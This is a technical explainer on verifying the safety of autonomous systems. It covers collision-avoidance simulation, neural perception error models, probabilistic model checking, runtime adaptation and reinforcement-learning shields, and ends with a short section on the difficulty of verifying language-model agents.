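Without uncertainty, TCAS always told the first aircraft to descend. With small errors in the measured heights, about half the time its first instruction to that aircraft was to climb. A single run therefore showed only one of two outcomes that were about equally likely.

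The last row of the table shows how much the results can depend on one assumption. Near-collisions appeared only when pilots sometimes ignored an advisory. The 80% response rate is uncertain. Stroeve and colleagues cite an analysis of recorded advisories that put the overall rate at 56%. In the same row, ACAS X had about twice as many near-collisions as TCAS, although it kept the aircraft further apart on average. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single encounter, and the researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from it. Studies of many encounters have found fewer near-collisions with ACAS X. The result does show that a comparison based on average distance, or on pilots who always obey, can favour the wrong system in a particular situation.

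Even this simulator models only the errors that working sensors make, so the researchers say that engineers must assess broken sensors separately.

### Checking a simulator against the world

Engineers can compare the simulated failure rate with the real one, but this is hardest for the rare failures they most need to simulate. If a simulator predicts one crash per million miles, they need about ten million real miles to see ten crashes. Ten crashes give a 95% interval from about half the observed rate to nearly double. Engineers who already have that much driving data also need the simulator less.

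Recent evidence is therefore strongest for human drivers, who have already driven enough miles for their crash rates to be measured. In the Autoware test, simulated and real human crash rates matched closely, which supports the model of the surrounding traffic. The match doesn't confirm the simulator's crash rate for Autoware, because that rate depends on how the software reacts in situations that real traffic may not produce. With robots, engineers can at least check the more common failures. For the robot that handed over table legs, 100 experiments were enough to show that the simulated version dropped them far more often than the real one.

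International rules now require manufacturers to address this gap. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools "meet strict credibility criteria". *ADS* (2026), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes the proposed text as requiring track and real-world testing as well as virtual testing. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the coverage and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

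London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes the January 2026 draft in more detail. Manufacturers would have to document their assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and explain differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and benefits from such rules, though these demands also make simulation more expensive to use.

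Documentation like this would help an assessor notice that a simulated pilot always obeys or that a simulated robot never drops anything, but it can't reveal an omission the manufacturer hasn't thought of. The regulations also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, which gives engineers a chance to find such omissions, but only after deployment.

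## Can a neural network be part of a verified system?

A model checker needs a finite list of states and a probability, or at least a range of probabilities, for every step. A neural network doesn't come in that form. It turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, using parameters that a training program has adjusted to fit examples. Many autonomous systems use neural networks to recognise their surroundings, choose their actions, or both.

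### Why a network doesn't fit into a finite model

Boeing is developing an experimental system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. With 256 levels for each colour value, there are about 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, so a model can't have a state for each one.

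Even with a faster computer, an engineer couldn't calculate how often TaxiNet is wrong without knowing the probability of each image at each position on the taxiway, which depends on the camera, the weather and the light. Some programs verify networks, but they typically check narrower properties, such as whether a small change to one particular input could change the output. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) point out that such checks don't establish that the whole system is safe.

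How engineers get around this depends on what the network does. If it only detects what is around the system and ordinary software makes the decisions, they can replace it in the model with its measured error rates. If the network chooses the actions, it is the policy, and they have to work out what those actions lead to.

### Putting error rates into the model

In Calinescu and colleagues' method, DeepDECS, engineers first run the network on test data and count how often it mistakes each situation for each of the others. They then add these error rates to a Markov chain that originally assumed perfect perception. Finally, a program searches for controllers that meet the requirements while relying only on the network's output, not on the true situation.

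In one of the two cases, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. The other machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A small neural network predicts whether they are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or to wait and look again. The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9.

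The researchers also recorded whether the network was confident, meaning that it gave its answer a score of at least 0.8 after calibration. On 49,000 test samples, it answered as follows:

| True situation | "Collision", confident | "Collision", unsure | "Clear", unsure | "Clear", confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 41.0% | 49.6% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Not on a collision course | 2.9% | 19.5% | 19.8% | 57.9% |

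With these rates and the model's travel times, a few simple controllers can be worked out by hand:

| Controller | Collision probability | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 20% | 10.5 s |
| Wait if the network predicts a collision | 2.8% | 12.3 s |
| Wait unless the network is confident that the way is clear | 1.2% | 14.0 s |
| Perfect perception | 0% | 11.2 s |

A controller that doesn't use the confidence score can also get down to 1.2%, but only by waiting at random on most "clear" predictions, which raises the average time to about 23 seconds.

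Calinescu and colleagues used PRISM to check many combinations of waiting probabilities and kept the best trade-offs between safety and time. They also tested whether each prediction stayed the same when its input changed slightly, and using both checks gave the best controllers. They prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. Even a check that is always wrong is informative, because its result can be reversed, and the search can ignore a random one.

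For comparison, they designed controllers that assumed the network's output was always correct. The network raises many false alarms, so collisions looked more common than they were, and only two of the resulting controllers appeared to meet the requirement.

The other DeepDECS case is a system that keeps drivers attentive in a car that may require them to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movements, heart rate and data from the car. The controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts, with limits on total risk and total annoyance over 45 minutes. None of the controllers designed as if the network were always right met both limits, but DeepDECS found controllers that did. The search took five hours on five processors, compared with less than an hour on a laptop for the robot case.

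The guarantee depends on the test data resembling what the system will meet in operation. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), presents a method that updates the network and its error rates during operation and computes a new controller from them.

### Errors that last

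An error rate doesn't show whether errors come singly or in runs. Suppose a detector misses a person in 2% of frames, and the robot hits the person if it misses three frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of three misses starting at a given frame is 0.02³, or 0.000008. But if each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0162, which is about 2,000 times higher for the same miss rate.

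Putting a range around the error rate doesn't account for misses that persist from one frame to the next. If the model allows any miss rate from 1% to 3% in each frame, the worst-case probability of three misses in a row is still only 0.03³, or 0.000027. The modeller has to add a state that records whether the detector missed the previous frame. The probability of a miss can then be 0.9 after a miss and 0.002 after a detection, which keeps the overall rate at about 2%. Estimating these probabilities requires video, because unrelated photographs can't show how long a miss lasts.

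Whether errors persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a sensor that misjudges where an oncoming car is. If rain is the cause, the errors at successive moments can be treated as independent. If the car's shiny surface is the cause, the error will continue, because the surface doesn't change.

In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle ahead more often prevented collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

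### Taxiing in the light and in the dark

Păsăreanu and colleagues built their model of TaxiNet from 11,108 images. In images where the aircraft was pointing along the centre line, for example, TaxiNet reported this correctly 67.5% of the time. PRISM then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The analysis assumes that the images are independent samples and that conditions don't change over time.

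They also added a guard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. About 17.9% of the test images failed. If failures were independent, three in a row would happen 0.6% of the time, but low sun could make every image fail for several minutes.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, dealt with one lasting cause of error by splitting the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far over two stretches of 20 steps. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of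 the time, the worst cases were:

| Light | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Redrawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single set of error rates for all images, as if an aircraft's surroundings flickered between day and night. This doesn't happen to real aircraft, but the result may not be far off as an average. TaxiNet's overall accuracy of about 70% suggests that roughly 43% of the images were bright. If so, aircraft that each stay in one kind of light would stray about 33% of the time. Correlation has much less effect here than in the pedestrian example. But the average hides that taxiing in the dark is 18 times as risky as in bright light, which matters to anyone deciding when to allow it.

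The light may also change in an unpredictable order. To handle this, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that still holds after any stretch, bright or dark, if it held before. If the aircraft strays with probability at most ε in each stretch under this condition, the probability that it strays during k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. When ε is 1%, the probability over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. The bound can be loose because it assumes the worst permitted position at the start of each stretch.

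Even within one kind of light, error rates change with distance. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance into bins and computed an exact binomial interval for the detection rate in each one, which gives an interval MDP. But the rate can also vary within a bin. Their artificial test detector has a detection rate of 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40, so a bin covering both would have an average near 50%, which is too high for the far end. They therefore widened each interval by an estimate of how much the rate changes within the bin. In tests with this detector, the resulting range contained the true probability of stopping safely at every bin width, whereas without the widening it did so only for very narrow bins.

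### Networks that choose actions

A network that chooses actions can be modelled without error rates, since it always gives the same output for the same input. It is difficult to verify because the input can take infinitely many values. Engineers can divide the possible inputs into cells and, for each cell, calculate a range that contains every output the network could give.

In an invented example, a robot's network has a single neuron. It sets the speed to 0.4d − 0.8 metres per second, or zero if that is negative, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest person. For distances from 3 to 4 metres, the speed is between 0.4 and 0.8. After one second, the remaining distance is between 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 metres. This range is safe to use but too wide, because it combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, whereas the network sets the lowest speed at that distance.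 The exact range is 2.6 to 3.2 metres. If the engineer splits the original 3-to-4-metre range in half and repeats the calculation for each half, the combined result narrows to between 2.4 and 3.4 metres.

If the system includes random events, such as a slipping wheel, the probability of landing in each cell depends on where the robot started within its current cell. The finite model is therefore an interval MDP. Where the network might choose either of two actions within a cell, the model includes both as a nondeterministic choice. The model checker then computes lower and upper bounds on the crash probability of the original system, including its network. If the bounds are too far apart, the engineer uses smaller cells.

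State explosion is a problem here too, since dividing each of six inputs into 100 intervals gives a trillion cells. The size of the network also matters. *Verisig* (2018) helped establish methods that verify systems with network controllers directly, without probabilities. A later method also analyses the actual network, but Calinescu and colleagues say it is practically infeasible for networks with thousands or millions of parameters.

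### Certificates for continuous systems

A certificate can avoid building the finite model. For the delivery robot, a certificate was a number for each state that one step of value iteration couldn't raise. If there are infinitely many states, a function V takes the place of the list. It must satisfy three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every failure state.
- E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) in every other state, where E is the average over the possible next states s′.

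The probability of ever failing from a state s is then at most V(s). The same rule underlies confidence sequences, where a gambler at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20. If V also falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step until the robot finishes, the run ends with probability 1.

For example, a network might steer a robot along a painted line. Each step halves the robot's offset y from the line, then the uneven floor adds a random push from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The robot fails if it is a metre off the line. One candidate for V is y², with y in metres. Its average next value is 0.25y² + 0.0004. This is lower than y² when the robot is more than about 2.3 centimetres off, but on the line itself V rises by 0.0004 on average.

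No useful certificate exists here for unlimited time, because a large enough push will eventually come, but the engineer can set a time limit. If V rises by at most b per step on average, the probability of failing within N steps is at most V(start) + Nb. For 50 steps starting on the line, that is 50 × 0.0004, or 2%. For the same robot, using V = y⁴ lowers the bound to about 0.003%. The true probability is far lower than that, so a high bound may only mean that the engineer chose a poor function.

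A real network would only roughly halve the offset, so a program has to search for V and check it. One way is to train a second network to act as V. The program then checks the third condition at each point of a grid, with a margin large enough to cover any variation between points. If the average fall in V changes by at most 2 per metre, and no offset is more than half a centimetre from a grid point, a fall of 0.01 at every grid point is enough. Points that fail the check go back into the training data.

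The number of grid points, like the number of cells, multiplies with each added input. DeepDECS's collision-prediction network has only 61 neurons in its main layers, but it takes five inputs, and a grid with 100 values for each would have ten billion points. Both approaches therefore suit networks that receive a few numbers, such as position and speed, but they can't cover every image a camera might take or every text a language model might read.

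### Proving some parts and testing the rest

A system may be safe without any guarantee about its network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines proofs about some components with simulation of others. Each component has a contract stating what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked by the program Lean, a batch of simulated runs, or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

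The main example is a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera whose neural network has no guarantee, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar meets its specification if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser meets its specification if there is no rain or snow. When both meet their specifications, the middle reading is accurate whatever the network outputs. For example, if the true distance is 30 metres and the radar reads 30.4, the laser 29.7 and the camera 80, the middle reading is 30.4, which is within the radar's specified error.

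Vin and colleagues proved this for the middle reading. They also proved that a shield, which overrides the normal speed controller, always brakes when the measured distance is too short. They assumed that the brakes work as specified at least 99% of the time. The proof about distance covered 35% of the driving situations, so the tool ran all its simulations on the other 65%.

The tool combines contracts by adding their failure probabilities, as the engineer did for the two health services. It multiplies their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%.

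They compared this with testing the whole system for the same time. Their other example is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind, where the proofs covered 53% of the situations:

| System | Proofs and simulation, 8 hours | Simulation alone, 8 hours | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | at least 94.59% safe | at least 91.55% safe | 99.8% |
| Drone | at least 99.81% safe | at least 99.61% safe | 99.9% |

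For the drone, the bound on the failure probability fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. This is about the drop expected under the zero-failure rule, because concentrating the runs on 47% of the situations is like doubling the number of runs.

The gain for the car is harder to explain. The combined method did better in 15 minutes than simulation alone did in eight hours, but skipping 35% of the situations should make testing only about one and a half times as fast. Part of the gain may come from the proof's assumption that the sensors meet their specifications. If the simulated sensors sometimes broke those specifications, testing the whole car would count the failures, but the combined method would not.

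The experiment also used a simulated camera in place of an actual neural network processing camera images. The simulated camera reported the true distance plus a little random noise, which is easier to handle than a network that misses a dark car for several seconds. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. Writing the car's proofs by hand took significant time, while Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The tool generates the statements to be proved from the contracts, and Lean checks each proof, so a mistake by the AI can't produce a false guarantee. The proof about the middle reading also doesn't depend on the camera network, so it stays valid if engineers retrain that network.

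## Can a guarantee hold while the system keeps adapting?

Unlike the proof about the car's middle distance reading, most guarantees depend on things that change during operation, such as the probabilities in the model or the system's own behaviour. Engineers have two main ways to deal with this. They can have the system recheck its requirements after each change, or restrict its choices so that the guarantee holds whatever it learns.

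### Checking again after each change

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, argued that adaptive software should run a probabilistic model checker on itself while it works. They describe a loop with four stages:

1. Monitor: observe what happens and update the probabilities in the model.
2. Analyse: check whether the updated model still meets the requirements.
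3. Plan: if it doesn't, check other configurations to find one that does.
4. Execute: switch to that configuration.

For the delivery robot, suppose that the return probability stays at 0.08 and only the corridor's crash rate p can change. An engineer computes the formula p/0.92 beforehand, and the robot's software fills in its latest estimate of p:

| Estimated p | Crash probability if the robot always takes the corridor | Is the corridor open? |
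|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09% | Yes |
| 0.0184 | 2.00% | Yes, but only just |
| 0.05 | 5.43% | No |

While the corridor is closed, the robot takes the yard, where its crash probability is 0.83%.

The 2012 paper applies the loop to a version of the health-support system for patients at home. In this system, 12% of analyses trigger an alarm. If the alarm service fails with probability x and the analysis service with probability y, the probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x. With x at 4% and y at 0.15%, this is 0.48%, just under the 0.5% limit. At the same y, the system exceeds the limit if x rises above about 4.2%.

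Patients can also request an alarm themselves. If one of those alarms fails, the estimate of x goes up, and the software may find that the limit no longer holds even though no alarm triggered by an analysis has failed yet. Calinescu and colleagues describe this as predicting a violation rather than detecting one.

### The gap between a change and its detection

Suppose the caretaker waxes the corridor floor and p jumps from 0.01 to 0.05. The formula is still correct, but the software still uses the old estimate of p. Until the estimate reflects the change, the robot keeps using the corridor and crashes on 5.43% of deliveries, while its latest check shows 1.09%.

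How long this takes depends on how much weight the old data gets. In Bayesian updating, the software combines an earlier estimate with new observations. If the earlier estimate counts as 1,000 attempts with 10 crashes, the new estimate is

(10 + new crashes) / (1,000 + new attempts)

At the new crash rate, the estimate passes 0.0184 after about 266 attempts, including 13 crashes. If the earlier estimate counts as only 100 attempts with one crash, this takes about 27 attempts. But a single crash in the next eight attempts would then close the corridor, and the chance of that is 8% even if the floor has not been waxed. One method that Calinescu and colleagues cite gives observations less weight as they age. The engineer still has to choose how quickly the weight falls, with the same trade-off between detecting a change sooner and closing the corridor unnecessarily.

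Change detection looks for a break in the data instead of waiting for an average to move. For example, the software could close the corridor whenever a crash comes soon after the previous one. Starting with an empty record, the averages are:

| Close the corridor after | Attempts before closing, if p = 0.05 | Crashes in that time | Attempts before a false alarm, if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 20 | 1 | 100 |
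| A crash within 50 attempts of the last | 42 | 2.1 | 353 |
| A crash within 20 attempts of the last | 51 | 2.6 | 649 |
| A crash within 5 attempts of the last | 108 | 5.4 | 2,140 |

All these rules need at least one crash before they react. Engineers can often do better by monitoring an event more common than crashes. Suppose the wheels slip on 10% of attempts on a normal floor and on 50% of attempts on a waxed one. If the software closes the corridor after the wheels slip on three attempts in a row, it reacts to the wax after 14 attempts and 0.7 crashes on average, and raises a false alarm about once in 1,110 attempts. This rule won't detect a new danger that doesn't make the wheels slip.

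Because of this gap, rechecking after each change can't keep every delivery below 2% unless something limits how far p can jump. A guarantee about the long-run average is more realistic. If the caretaker waxes the floor once every 5,000 attempts and the robot takes 51 attempts to react, each waxing causes about two extra crashes, which raises the average crash rate per attempt by 0.04 percentage points.

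Closing the corridor also stops the robot from collecting data about it. The wax may wear off within a week, but the robot won't find out unless it sometimes tries the corridor again, at the risk of a crash.

### Making the check fast enough

The time spent on checking adds to the delay. There are several ways to reduce it, and each one gives something up.

Formulas prepared beforehand are the fastest option. Calinescu and colleagues say that evaluating them takes negligible computation, whatever the size of the system. But a formula covers only the values that the engineer left as variables, so a robot that gains a new route needs a new formula.

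Incremental checking reuses old results by dividing the model into groups of states that can all reach one another and recomputing only the groups that a change affects. Suppose a robot crosses one building and then another, without going back. If a floor changes in the first building, the results for the second are still valid, but if a floor changes in the second, the program may have to recompute both, because the risk calculated for the first includes what could happen in the second. Incremental checking has cut checking time by a factor of up to 100, but it helps much less if the robot can move freely between all its locations, because they then form a single group.

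The system can also check likely configurations in advance, or check many configurations together as a family, an approach that Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention in their survey. Checking in advance uses spare computing time and helps only if the system correctly guesses what will happen next.

Simulation during operation can handle larger systems, but its results are only estimates, which are least reliable for rare failures.

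### ENTRUST: an underwater vehicle and a currency trader

ENTRUST, from Calinescu and colleagues' work on assurance cases, combines the loop with checks made before deployment. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. It can change its speed and switch sensors on and off, which gives 147 configurations. After each change, PRISM checks all of them, and the software picks the one with the best balance of energy use and speed among those that meet both requirements.

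| Event | Sensors chosen | Speed chosen | Measurements per 10 m if the vehicle hadn't adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 and 3 | 2.8 m/s | At least 20 |
| Sensor 3 slows down | 1 and 2 | 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| Sensor 2 slows down | 1 and 3 | 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 both slow down | 1 | 2.1 m/s | 7 |

Keeping all three sensors on would have provided enough measurements but used too much energy. The vehicle also briefly switched on its unused sensors from time to time to check whether they had recovered. This is similar to trying the corridor again, except that testing a sensor is harmless.

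The other case was a currency-trading system that chooses between two providers for each of six services, which gives 64 combinations. At least 90% of its runs must succeed, and the services may take at most five seconds in total. Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. The time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for systems with up to hundreds of configurations.

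If the software can't find a valid configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops and the trading system places no orders. The researchers verified this fallback rule with an ordinary model checker before deployment. The rule doesn't depend on estimated probabilities, so it stays valid however the sensors or services change. It does require a safe state that the system can enter at any time, which an underwater vehicle may have but an aircraft in flight doesn't.

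The simulated sensors reported their new rates directly to the software, so the experiments tested how well the system responds once it has the new rates, but not how long it takes to detect a change.

### ActivFORMS: a sensor network that simulates its options

In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar used simulation for the check and tested it on a real network of 15 battery-powered sensor units in university buildings in Leuven. The units send data packets to a central gateway, either directly or through one another. Interference and traffic vary, and the network must lose no more than 10% of its packets on average while using as little energy as possible.

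The network can change its settings once every 9.5 minutes, and the software has 8 of those minutes to compare 216 configurations. Weyns and Iftikhar compared their method with exhaustive checking in PRISM and with a common practice that needs no checking, which is to transmit at full power and send every packet by every available route. Over 12 hours, the averages were:

| Method | Packets lost | Energy used (coulombs) | Time to adapt |
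|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, all routes | 2.6% | 17.2 | None |
| Simulation | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| Exhaustive checking | 6.1% | 13.3 | 8 minutes (unfinished) |

Exhaustive checking did worse because it covered only about eight of the 216 configurations before time ran out. In a separate test, it took about 17 seconds per configuration, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for the underwater vehicle. The choice between the two methods therefore depends heavily on model size.

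The simulations estimated each configuration's packet loss to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence. This margin is fairly loose when the software picks the least resource-intensive of 216 configurations, because it will tend to favour those whose loss it has underestimated. In one decision, it chose a configuration with an estimated loss of 9.5%, so the true loss could easily have exceeded the 10% limit. This did no harm here, because the measured average was far below the limit. For a network of 25 units, with 7,776 configurations, the check would take 26 minutes. Accepting wider margins of error, including five percentage points for packet loss, would reduce that to 6.5 minutes.

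Weyns and Iftikhar also added a requirement while the network was running, a limit on how long packets are delayed. The average delay fell from 18.6% of a cycle to nothing measurable, but packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1% and checking took about twice as long. The software couldn't handle the new requirement until an engineer had written a model of the delay, verified the updated software and loaded it.

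The method assumes that the surroundings change much more slowly than the system adapts. It also doesn't cover requirements about rare events, such as a one-in-a-million crash.

### Shields

Restricting what the system can do avoids some of these delays. Before a learning system acts, a program called a shield removes the actions whose computed risk is too high, and the system chooses from the rest.

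In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) define an action's risk as the lowest probability of a failure achievable after taking it. For the delivery robot, the risk is 0.83% for the yard and 2.07% for the corridor. The corridor figure assumes that the robot takes the yard after any return. Their shield blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the safest action's risk. The corridor is 2.5 times as risky as the yard, so a shield with a multiple of 2 blocks it and one with a multiple of 3 allows it. Other shields use a fixed limit, and a limit of 2% would block the corridor.

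The shield needs a model of only what affects safety. In Jansen and colleagues' main example, the arcade game Pac-Man, the shield has to track the player and the ghosts but not the dots the player collects. This cuts the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They reduced the work further by looking only ten steps ahead and computing the risk from each ghost separately. Building the largest shield still took almost six hours.

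A shield can improve performance during training, because a learner that survives longer learns more from each game. Over 300 training games on a small map with one ghost, the win rate was 84% with a shield and 4% without. In a simulated warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. But the shielded player won 7% of its games against three ghosts and none against four, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding it.

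Shields can also make a system slower. If a shield always blocks the corridor, the delivery robot needs 1.65 attempts per delivery instead of 1.09. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields with limits of 1% and 0.1% made a learner keep a minimum distance from lava in a grid world, which rules out any shortcut along the edge.

### What a shield guarantees

The usual kind of shield with a 2% limit can let the total crash probability exceed 2%. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, each with a safe route and a shortcut that has a 1% crash probability. At every junction, the shield calculates a 1% risk for taking the shortcut now and the safe routes afterwards, so it allows the shortcut. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

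The shield guarantees that, after any action it allows under the limit, the robot still has some way to keep its risk from that point within 2%. As Jansen and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that the robot will do so. They also consider a stricter shield that assumes the worst possible choices later. This would bound the total risk, but it might block too many actions or even leave the learner with none.

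For the ten junctions, the shield can solve this by recording the risk already taken. If it allows two shortcuts and then blocks the rest, the total risk stays at 1.99%. This gets harder when chance decides the robot's situation. Suppose the robot starts at the north door on half of all mornings and at the south door on the others, and each door has a safe route and a shortcut with a 4% crash probability. A robot that takes the shortcut from only one door has a total risk of 2%, and one that takes it from both has a total risk of 4%.

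On a north morning, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the south door. If it allows both shortcuts, it lets an unsafe robot through, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe robot. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with any safe policy. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both.

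They therefore build shields that enforce the limit and interfere as little as they can. Each shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of actions the learner tried, adding permissions one at a time and keeping each one only if the worst case stays within the limit. In the example, it might allow the north shortcut, which uses up the whole 2%, and then refuse the south one.

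A shield can also collect these permissions during operation, but it must wait until a run ends before using new ones. If it updated mid-run, it would allow the north shortcut on a first morning at the north door, and the south shortcut on a first morning at the south door. Each decision looks safe by itself, but the robot's risk on that first morning would be 4%.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on two learners that ignored safety. One managed a device's power supply, with the failure probability limited to 5%, and the other flew a delivery drone, with a limit of 20%.

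| Shield | Power: failures | Power: actions allowed | Drone: failures | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Allows only the safest actions | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| Usual probabilistic shield | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built during operation | 4.7% | 84% | 16.0% | 54% |
| New shield, built from a log | 5.0% | 85% | 20.0% | 66% |

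The usual shield blocked nothing in either case, so the power-management system failed almost ten times as often as its limit allowed. In many of the other tests, the usual shield allowed only the safest actions. The new shields stayed within the limit every time. They need more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, where the largest model had only 87,000 states.

### When the shield's model is wrong

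All these guarantees assume that the shield's model is correct. If the model has a crash rate of 0.01 for the corridor but the true rate is 0.05, a shield with a 2% limit allows the corridor every time, and the robot crashes on up to 5.43% of deliveries. If the model overestimates the crash rate instead, the shield can block a safe route. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield built on wrong assumptions can also stop the system from ever finishing its task.

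One response is to learn the probabilities during operation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with wide ranges for the probabilities and recomputes the shield as data comes in. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, so it may never get the data that would show the action to be safe. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, so it gets the data, but some of that data may come from failures. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known and that the surroundings don't change, so it can correct a poor initial estimate but doesn't handle changes such as a newly waxed floor.

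*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) allows the surroundings to differ between training runs, as long as they stay within what the proof covers. The shield limits the risk in each run, and multiplying that limit by the number of runs gives a bound on the total risk. For example, to keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 runs below 5%, the limit for each run has to be 0.005%.

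Engineers can also combine shielding with repeated checking. The system in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) has a library of rule lists, each of which blocks certain actions. Before every task, it builds a model from the latest observations, and PRISM computes lower and upper bounds on the worst case under the current list. The system keeps the list only if the less favourable bound meets every requirement. Otherwise it looks for another list in the library, and if none passes, it generates a new one. Within a task, the guarantee covers any choice the rules allow, but the system does not account for a change during the task until the next check.

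The hardest case is a system that leaves the conditions it was designed for. The 2025 work on specification repair revises the shield's yes-or-no assumptions during operation when the surroundings break them. In tests on a mine-pump controller and the video game Seaquest, learners with the revised shields followed their rules and scored close to the best possible, while fixed controllers could do much worse.

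*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with changes in how the system moves, such as those a slippery floor might cause for the delivery robot. The shield infers the change from recent movements, predicts what each action would do, and adds a safety margin based on its past prediction errors. In simulations outside the training conditions, it consistently had fewer safety violations than other methods and added little computing time. Its theoretical guarantee is a bound on the average rate of violations, which depends on how accurate the predictions are. The shield must learn from earlier data to recognise a change, so the guarantee is weakest for changes unlike any in that data.

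## Can these methods verify agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Anything the agent reads can change what it does next, so it can adapt within a single run without retraining. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) argues that the question for such agents is now how probable a failure is, rather than whether they will fail. Simulation and probabilistic model checking can estimate that probability, but they need a realistic test or a model, and both are harder to get for these agents.

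### What differs from a drone

The state of the drone that collected objects consisted of its current activity, its battery level and a few other quantities. An agent's state is all the text it has read and written so far. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 pieces. TaxiNet's camera could produce far more images than that, but engineers knew that staying on the taxiway depended on the aircraft's position and heading, so their model could leave out the rest of the image. With text, one sentence in a long document can change what the agent does, and nobody can list all such sentences in advance.

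The agent may also act differently when it gets the same prompt twice, because language models usually pick each word piece at random from a probability distribution. This is less of a problem, because a Markov chain can represent this randomness, like that of an attempt at the corridor, once someone has measured the probabilities.

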